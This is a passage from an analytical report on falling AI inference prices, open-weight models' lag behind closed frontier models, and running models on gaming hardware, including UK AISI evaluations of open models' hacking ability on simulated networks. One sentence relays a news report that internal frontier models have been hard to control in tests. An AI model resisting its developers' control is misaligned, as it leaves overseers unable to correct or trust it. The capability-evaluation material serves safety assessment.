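| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model at a score | 9- to 900-fold | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| WeirdML, 2023–2025 | Coding tasks, cheapest model at a score | 64-fold | 1.1 years |
| Roodman, since 2023 | Benchmark questions, cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
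| *The Price of Progress*, 2024–2025 | Whole benchmark runs, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Zhu, 2025–2026 | Tokens, all models on sale | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

### Margins, subsidies and competition

A provider's price depends on its gross margin, the share of the price left after it has paid for running the model:

price = cost / (1 − margin)

At a margin of 50%, the price is twice the cost, and at 80% it is five times the cost. A company that gives up an 80% margin can therefore cut its price to a fifth without saving any energy.

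OpenAI may have done something like this with GPT-5.6 Luna. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, three weeks after release. The cost of running Luna is very unlikely to have fallen that much in three weeks. If the cost stayed the same and the new price covers it, the margin before the cut was at least 80%. If the new price doesn't cover the cost, OpenAI is now selling at a loss. The 725-fold fall since o3 may include this cut, in which case a factor of five came from one pricing decision.

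Margins also distort comparisons between models. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times that of the open-weight Kimi K2.6, for which Moonshot charges $4 per million. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin on its GPT models while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much per output token to run.

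List prices can be wrong in either direction. The MIT team removed models priced at zero from its data because these were probably promotional offers, but a partial subsidy looks like any other low price. Large customers often negotiate discounts that outsiders can't see. If those discounts have grown, Zhu points out, the prices buyers pay have fallen faster than list prices.

To get closer to cost, the MIT team looked only at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can host one, so a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to cheaper hosts. Among best-value open models, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on mock AIME. The researchers divided these figures by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper chips, which left 3.2 and 3.3. They conclude that better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation, cut the cost of inference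 about threefold a year. Using Epoch's newer chip estimate of 49% a year would barely change the result, leaving 3.1.

The threefold rate depends much more on the choice of models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year (interval 0.6 to 2.4), so the threefold rate describes the best open models, not typical ones. The MIT team compares its estimate with the 3.1-fold gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attributed to better models in their study of intelligence per watt. But that gain took two years, or about 1.8-fold a year, and was a rise in accuracy rather than a fall in cost.

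If prices fall faster across all models than among open ones, shrinking margins are a possible reason. The ratio between the two rates is 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on mock AIME, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. The evidence is more suggestive for models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, where the price of closed models dropped suddenly and the price of open models did not. A technical advance would probably have made open models cheaper too, at least after a while, so the researchers suspect that competition forced closed providers to cut their margins. They also say their trend line fits this group poorly. Providers can cut margins only until the price reaches the cost, so a forecast shouldn't extend such price drops for years.

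Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the method when they discussed an earlier version of it online. Even the cheapest host of an open model may set up its machines for fast responses, which means smaller batches and a higher cost per token than necessary. A change in how fast customers want their answers could then look like a change in efficiency. In that earlier version, input token prices fell almost twice as fast as output token prices. Reasoning models produce many output tokens, so their users benefit less than the blended price suggests.

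### When chips are scarce

A shortage can push prices above cost even when many hosts compete. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. The total was about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million a second with 128,000 tokens of input, as in long coding sessions.

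Epoch estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, has been growing about tenfold. It puts potential demand from software engineers alone at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, so demand from long coding sessions could already exceed the supply. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, Epoch expects tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The forecast is uncertain because the demand figures mix large and small models, and a token from a small model takes much less computing power.

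Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the earlier estimate but well below tenfold, and that demand for AI chips continued to exceed supply. But *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that tokens were getting cheaper. Both could be true if users are moving to smaller models, as Epoch predicted, because that lowers the average price of a token even if the largest models don't get cheaper.

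A provider that becomes more efficient during a shortage can serve more customers at the same price, so efficiency affects how many people can use a model before it affects what they pay. Prices would understate the efficiency gain until supply caught up, and might then fall quickly without any new technical progress.

### The best models have not become cheaper to run

The best available benchmark scores have become more expensive to achieve, even as the price of any given score has fallen. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the record-holding model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This estimate is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Across all models in the data, the price of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose, and some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

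Both trends can hold at once because a better score may need much more computation. If the price of a fixed amount of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. At a talk in July 2026, Cameron and Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis said that some models used over $20 worth of tokens on a single office task, such as preparing a slide for a company takeover.

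The MIT team also estimated how much progress came from spending more. Holding the price of a run constant slowed the improvement of best-value models by about half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a quarter on mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Higher spending therefore explains much of the progress on science questions but relatively little of it in mathematics and programming.

Some of the extra spending pays for bigger jobs. A task that would take a person a day costs more to complete than one that would take ten minutes, whether a person or an AI does it, so a rising bill per task doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming less affordable compared with human work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the high price is also temporary because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, even though users pay for inference every time.

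But a higher starting price delays the date at which a small budget is enough. In the formula t = log(c / b) / log(g), c is the cost when the ability first appears. If that cost is h times higher for each year's new abilities, the wait for a fixed budget grows every year by

log(h) / log(g)

With prices falling 13-fold a year, the wait grows by about 5 months each year if h = 3, and by about 14 months if h = 18. People with small budgets could then fall further behind the frontier even though everything they can already afford keeps getting cheaper.

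The price of a particular ability can still fall quickly. On mock AIME, models that cost $0.10 to run reached about the same score as $1.00 models had three months earlier. At the average rate for that benchmark, a tenfold fall in price would have taken 11 months.

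## How long open-weight models take to catch up

A low price helps only the people a provider is willing to serve. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model as good as the provider's, anyone with the hardware can use it. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ partly because researchers test different abilities and partly because they use different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

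### General ability

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 7 points. In May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points for the year so far.

These two results don't show that the lag grew. The earlier interval includes four months, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. In October it averaged the lag over different scores, leaving out scores that no open model had reached yet. In May it took the best open model available on each day and measured how much earlier the closed frontier had reached that level, so the result also includes the time spent waiting for the next open release.

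The wait between open-weight releases can be a large part of the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

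Most of the major models Raschka examined were two to six months behind on the day their weights came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. The lag is smallest on release day and grows until the next leading open model comes out. If a new open leader came out every three months and each was two months behind on release, the average lag over the year would be three and a half months.

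Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar lag from a different kind of measurement. It uses data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. The closed models' task length was 1.74 times that of the open ones, and it doubled every 5.5 months. The lag was therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch's.

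### How 8 points became four months

Epoch's two figures for 2026 don't seem to fit together. It compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The scores in Epoch's tables imply that the frontier rose by 12 to 16 points a year, depending on which models one starts and ends with. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take

12 × 8 / 14 ≈ 7 months

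Most of the difference arises because Epoch applies its lenient 5% rule for catching up to the gap in months but not to the gap in points. An open model can therefore be several points behind a closed one but zero months behind it. Epoch reports that the lag rises from four months to six if the open model must score higher than the closed one.

The remaining month may arise because the frontier rises in jumps. In Epoch's May 2026 table, Gemini 3 Pro raised it from 150.0 to 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April, so by the strict rule its lag starts on that November day, when the frontier was already 1.9 points above it. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and scored 159.4, 7.8 points more than Kimi K2.6. At 14 points a year, that gap converts to 6.6 months, but Gemini 3 Pro had become the first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6's score only 5.1 months earlier.

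Six months is the better estimate of when an open model will match today's best closed model. An open model might plausibly match it after four months, so the shorter estimate is more useful for preparing defences.

How many months a gap in points represents also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166 in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November. Raschka dates the release of Fable 5.1 to 1 September, so Anthropic's models gained 8 points in about ten weeks. At that pace, an 8-point gap would be a lag of less than two and a half months.

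### Why indices disagree about when the gap was widest

The published histories of the gap contradict each other. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the gap was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out, and had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The comparison described earlier, which dated every lag to the open model's release, covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. In that study, the gap was narrowest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, and has grown since.

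Some of the disagreement is about individual models:

| Open-weight model | One estimate | Another estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | No lag (Epoch AI, October 2025) | 2.3 months (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) | 3.5 months (from Epoch AI's October 2025 scores) |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months behind o1-preview (Raschka) | Had not yet matched o1-preview (Cloutier and colleagues, introduced below) |

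Whether Llama 3.1 405B counts as having caught up depends on the rule for ties. Epoch rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, although Llama scored two points lower.

For DeepSeek V3, the choice of tasks matters more. The version of the Intelligence Index that yaroslavvb used consists of tests that are hard for today's models, and models from 2023 and 2024 score so low on them that a few questions can change their order. That version puts DeepSeek V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. In Epoch's October 2025 table, DeepSeek V3 is more than five points above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to pass DeepSeek V3 were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

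Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think any single set of tests will mislead if used over several years. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. In their account, a closed developer starts each era by jumping ahead with a new kind of training, and others then work out how to copy it. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o on the first era's tests in December 2024, three months after o1-preview had started the second era. December 2024 could therefore count as the end of the first gap or the middle of the second.

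Cloutier and colleagues also find that open models catch up with the first closed model of each era in roughly half the time it took in the previous era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. This is weak evidence for a trend because it rests on three eras, and they chose the models and benchmarks by judgement. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, the time to catch up is six months.

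Uneven release dates add more noise. Lambert's (2026) timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* lists none between August 2025 and February 2026, and then one a month from June to August 2026. The lag would probably look much longer in January 2026 than in August 2026, even if open developers had progressed steadily.

Benchmark tuning and leaked test questions can also distort a trend. If open developers work hardest on the most widely cited tests, the gap on those tests will shrink faster than the gap in ability. An index made of popular public tests is the most exposed to this distortion.

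Extending a straight line through such data gives a poor forecast. Dborin, in *Prediction*, used the gap on the Intelligence Index to predict that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind, though on a different Artificial Analysis index. Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would repeat the mistake. They show the length of tasks that open models can complete doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, which would close the gap in about 11 months if both rates held.

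### The lag for hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has directly measured how far open-weight models lag in dangerous cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

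AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding software flaws or analysing a program without its source code. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten years. The models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

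GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the scores with earlier results. When it used all 96 and allowed 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

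AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. It built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must complete a series of steps in order. The main one imitates a company network with about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI generally averaged the results of ten runs per model, each limited to 100 million tokens.

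GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even at release, so V4-Pro's lag on the long attack must have been more than seven months. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model.

AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

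AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in similar internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The July result suggests that the gap narrowed, but GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match them.

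Open-weight models took about as long to catch up as before. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched the closed model on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, so July's estimate was still right.

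Other assessments of hacking ability give similar lags. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch's separate index for cyber abilities and puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) finds that the same model has strong abilities of the kind Anthropic had announced with Mythos Preview about five months before. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in warning about open ones. But Lambert, who thinks others exaggerated the danger, also judges that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold set by Mythos, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

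A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's figure of a four-month lag because the closed models had improved so much in April.

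### What the open models cost in AISI's tests

AISI also compared costs, using the prices that each developer advertises:

| Open model | Closed model compared | Closed, per task | Open, per task | Closed, per range run | Open, per range run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $6.12 | about $85 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $0.28 | about $85 | $1.19 |

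The task prices cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they compare the cost of equal results. Each range run uses a fixed 100 million tokens, however far the model gets. DeepSeek V4-Pro's run cost about a seventieth as much as a Claude run, but the model completed fewer steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price.

On the narrow tasks, the size of the cost saving did not predict how long the two open models took to catch up. Their lags were nearly the same, at four and five months, but one was 2.5 times cheaper per task than the closed model it matched, and the other was 45 times cheaper. Two cases can't settle whether falling costs predict the spread of abilities, and the prices include whatever margin or subsidy each company chose. AISI also ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed.

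### Whether benchmarks flatter open models

Several kinds of evidence suggest that open models are further behind than most benchmarks show. The 17-benchmark comparison found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the nine tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight whose questions are at least partly secret. Leaked questions and tuning models to the tests would raise scores mainly on tests with public questions. Epoch acknowledges that this may make its own four-month estimate too short.

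Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because private tests also differ from public ones in other ways. For example, all three benchmarks in the comparison's reasoning category are private, and open models may be worse at that kind of problem. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

People who use the models for work also report a difference. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their composite test. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that its cyber abilities were lower than those of Opus 4.8. Interconnects'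 *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that a difference could last because closed developers may be able to train their models directly on feedback from users, which developers who only publish weights don't receive.

Defenders of the shorter estimates can reply that private tests are biased against open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers instead of the developers' own, and setup faults there can lower a model's score. Some companies with closed models have also had more access to supposedly private questions. OpenAI had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed providers' servers during testing. Either kind of access would make closed models reach a given score earlier than they should, so the lag would look too long.

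The use of open models is also evidence that their abilities extend beyond benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They report that Fireworks, which hosts models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the daily volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

Four months is probably too short an estimate of how long open-weight models take to match frontier models in general ability, and six to ten months is more likely. But an attacker only needs a model that can do a particular harmful task reliably, even if it is weaker at other tasks. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is more relevant to hacking than any general index, though it comes from simulations and covers no other dangerous ability.

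### The internal frontier

Almost all of these lags start on the day a closed model became available to the public, which is later than the day the company finished it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. Raschka's 175-day lag for Amazon Ergo starts at Fable 5's release. Counted from mid-February, it would be 289 days, or nine and a half months.

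When a model's release is restricted, researchers have to choose the date from which to measure the lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected defenders of important software. An index of publicly available models leaves it out, while Fasano and colleagues measure their five-month lag from the announcement. Starting from mid-February would make it almost seven months.

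The gap between internal and public models may now be large. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. It also reported that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

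If closed companies stopped releasing their best models, the measured lag would become misleading. After a year without new releases, open models would have long passed the last public score, probably within the first few months, and every chart would show that the gap had closed. Meanwhile, the companies' internal models would have kept improving, perhaps faster than the open ones, because competitors could no longer train on their answers. The charts would still correctly show which abilities the public could use, but not how soon the strongest abilities would spread.

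### The decision to publish

For open-weight models to catch up, a developer must also publish its weights, and one that matches the frontier may choose not to. Two Chinese companies made opposite choices in autumn 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and said that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but did not publish the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If Alibaba's claim is correct, another company has matched the frontier, but Qwen4-Max has not changed the open-weight lag.

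For some time, Alibaba has released the weights of some models and withheld those of others. Epoch's May 2026 table lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API, with a score of 144.9. An open-weight Qwen3 model from two months earlier has a slightly higher score of 145.8. So the withheld model isn't always the better one, and a company's past releases don't reliably predict its next one.

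Meta's decision in April 2026 to offer Muse Spark only through an API probably lengthened the lag by months. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Muse Spark has an ECI of 155.1, a score that closed models had first reached on 5 February. The best open-weight model on 20 April was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6, which a closed model had first passed five months earlier. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the strict lag on that day would have been about two and a half months instead of five. Both scores have wide margins of error, but the difference would result from Meta's release decision rather than from how efficiently any model runs.

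Safety concerns can also delay a release or change what the public gets. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety tests because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal may have lengthened the lag for hacking without affecting other abilities.

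Interconnects expects the long-term course of open models to depend more on economics than on ability. Efficiency may affect those economics in opposite directions. A model that is cheap to run is more useful to people who download it, so publishing it may win its developer more users. But rival hosts can also serve it more cheaply, which makes it harder for the developer to earn back the cost of training.

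## From data centre to consumer hardware

Even after a developer publishes a model's weights, people need a powerful enough computer to run it at home. In 2025, small models that fit on one gaming graphics card took about 6 to 12 months to match the benchmark scores of frontier models. Newer small models still keep up on many tests but fall far behind on some, and the largest open models have become much too big for a home computer.

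### Memory, bandwidth and power

A device needs enough memory to hold all of a model's parameters, enough bandwidth to read them quickly and enough power to keep reading them. The memory for the parameters is

memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At four bits per parameter, a model with 40 billion parameters takes 20 GB, which fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 TB, which would require 44 of those cards to hold. In its launch post, Moonshot gives the parameter count and recommends running the model on 64 or more data-centre chips, because it runs more efficiently across a large group of closely linked chips.

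This sum is a minimum, because the card must also store the record of the conversation and the software's own data. To estimate what fits, Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 gibibytes for a record of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 gibibytes for overhead. (A gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) By this estimate, the RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, and the older 24 GB RTX 4090 can hold one of about 27 billion.

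Reasoning models often write far more than 8,000 tokens. Epoch estimates that the key-value cache for 20,000 tokens takes up 15 gibibytes, which would leave room on the RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer designs shrink the cache, so some models lose less memory to it.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a graphics card can generate text, because the card normally reads the whole model from memory for each token. According to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, a four-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model from August 2026, takes about 17 GB, and the RTX 5090 can read 1.8 terabytes per second. One user can therefore get at most about 105 tokens a second, unless the software produces several tokens from each reading. Tom's Hardware warns that a model that fits on a card can still be frustrating to use, for example because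 too little memory remains for long conversations or because the software is slow.

Based on the A100's figures, this model needs about 1.8 joules per token. Generating 20 tokens a second would then take 36 watts, which a large laptop can supply. A phone with 5 watts available would generate fewer than three tokens a second, even if it had enough memory.

### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

Epoch AI measured how far consumer hardware lags behind the frontier in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, published in August 2025. It took the best open-weight models that fit on the top gaming card of the time, allowing up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted one straight line to these models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, and averaged the distance between the lines.

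| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena rating | 12.4 months |

Individual models give similar results. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. The first closed model in Epoch's table to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, 7.3 months earlier.

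The three shorter lags aren't independent, because the Intelligence Index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. LMArena instead rates models by asking users to vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It has no fixed list of questions for developers to prepare for, though they can still train a model to write in a style that voters like. The longer lag on this measure fits Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. The lag in real use may therefore be somewhat longer than the tests show.

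The lag on LMArena may also have been shrinking. The small models gained 125 points a year, while the frontier gained 80. The small models can't keep gaining faster indefinitely, because the frontier includes every released model and so no small model can score above it.

Epoch counted only models that fit entirely on the card, which excludes many mixture-of-experts models and probably made the lag look longer than it was. Epoch thinks allowing slower ways of running larger models would reduce the lag modestly. Another choice may have made the lag look shorter. Epoch assumed four-bit weights when it decided which models fit, but many of the scores probably come from higher-precision versions, so a home user may get a slightly worse model than the scores suggest.

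### GPT-4 and Gemma 2

Google's Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, was the first small model in Epoch's table to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on both measures the table lists for GPT-4.

| | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 31% | 36% |
| LMArena rating | 1,275 | 1,286 |
| Parameters | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 27 billion |
| Memory for parameters at four bits | 900 GB | 13.5 GB |

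Gemma 2 has about one sixty-seventh as many parameters as GPT-4. At four bits per parameter, GPT-4 would have needed at least 29 gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each, while Gemma 2 needs one.

The match is less impressive than the 67-fold size ratio makes it look. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the ratio depends on an outside estimate. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as many people believe, the saving in computation per token is also much smaller than 67-fold. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a five-point lead could easily be chance. A rating lead of 11 points means voters would prefer Gemma 2 about 52% of the time. Neither measure tests long tasks or tool use.

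Even the lag depends on which closed model we measure from. Gemma 2 came out 12 months after that version of GPT-4, but 15 months after the original, which had scored 33%. If we measure from November 2023, when a closed model first reached Gemma 2's score of 36%, the lag is 7.6 months.

If the model size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months, as the densing law predicts, a 67-fold reduction takes about 21 months. The actual wait was shorter, probably because GPT-4 was larger than it had to be.

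### A comparison from 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have updated its study, but newer models allow a rough comparison. HyperAI's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes an April 2026 report by Artificial Analysis. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning, and Google's Gemma 4 31B came close to GPT-5 at low reasoning. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier, so the lag at that level was at most eight months.

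Qwen3.8 27B did better still. On 17 August 2026, three days after its release, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reported that it had scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2, a two-month-old model with about 28 times as many parameters. In June, GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. Qwen3.8 27B was therefore nearly level with a closed model about five and a half months older than itself. That lag is slightly shorter than the 6.3 months Epoch had found on an earlier version of the index.

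The small model still falls short on some individual tests. The scores for Qwen3.8 27B come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, and the others come from Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face.

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.5% | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 79.8% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 46.6% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
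| CritPt (research-level physics) | 5.4% | 20.9% | 23.4% |

The best GPQA Diamond score in Epoch's 2025 table was 87%, from xAI's Grok 4, so a model that runs on one gaming card now beats every model in that table on this test. On CritPt, however, Qwen3.8 27B solves only a quarter as many problems as GLM-5.2. On τ³-Banking, a test of customer-service agents, it scores 48%, far above GLM-5.2's 27% and Kimi K3's 33%, though both are larger models. Differences in testing dates and set-ups may explain part of that lead, and they make small differences between these models' scores meaningless.

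The model does much worse on newer tests. It scores 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 5.6% on version 4.1. It scored 52 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index but only 20 on the current one, which uses harder tests. A score of 20 is still well above the median of 11 for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. A lag calculated from the older tests may therefore be too short.

High scores also take a lot of reasoning. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026), Willison describes running the 17 GB version on a small Nvidia desktop and a laptop with 128 GB of memory. At the default setting, the model spent 21 minutes and about 25,500 tokens drawing a pelican on a bicycle. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes but drew a worse picture. The model also repeatedly hit his software's default limit of 8,192 tokens, about the length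 Epoch assumed when calculating what fits on a card.

Working users are more cautious about local models than benchmark scores would suggest. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, rejects the claim that earlier Qwen models of this size come near Anthropic's Claude Opus. Ellis, who runs a small software company, found local models useful enough that a workstation card paid for itself in two or three months. But he couldn't trust the model to work unsupervised, because it sometimes repeated itself endlessly or made things up. These faults showed up most when he compressed the model to fit a consumer card. That matters for long tasks such as hacking, where one endless loop can end the attempt.

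### When the best open models outgrow the home

The open-weight lag and the consumer-hardware lag can move apart because developers can publish a model of any size. The largest open models have grown quickly:

| Open-weight model | Released | Total parameters | Memory at four bits | 32 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 203 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 11 |
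| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

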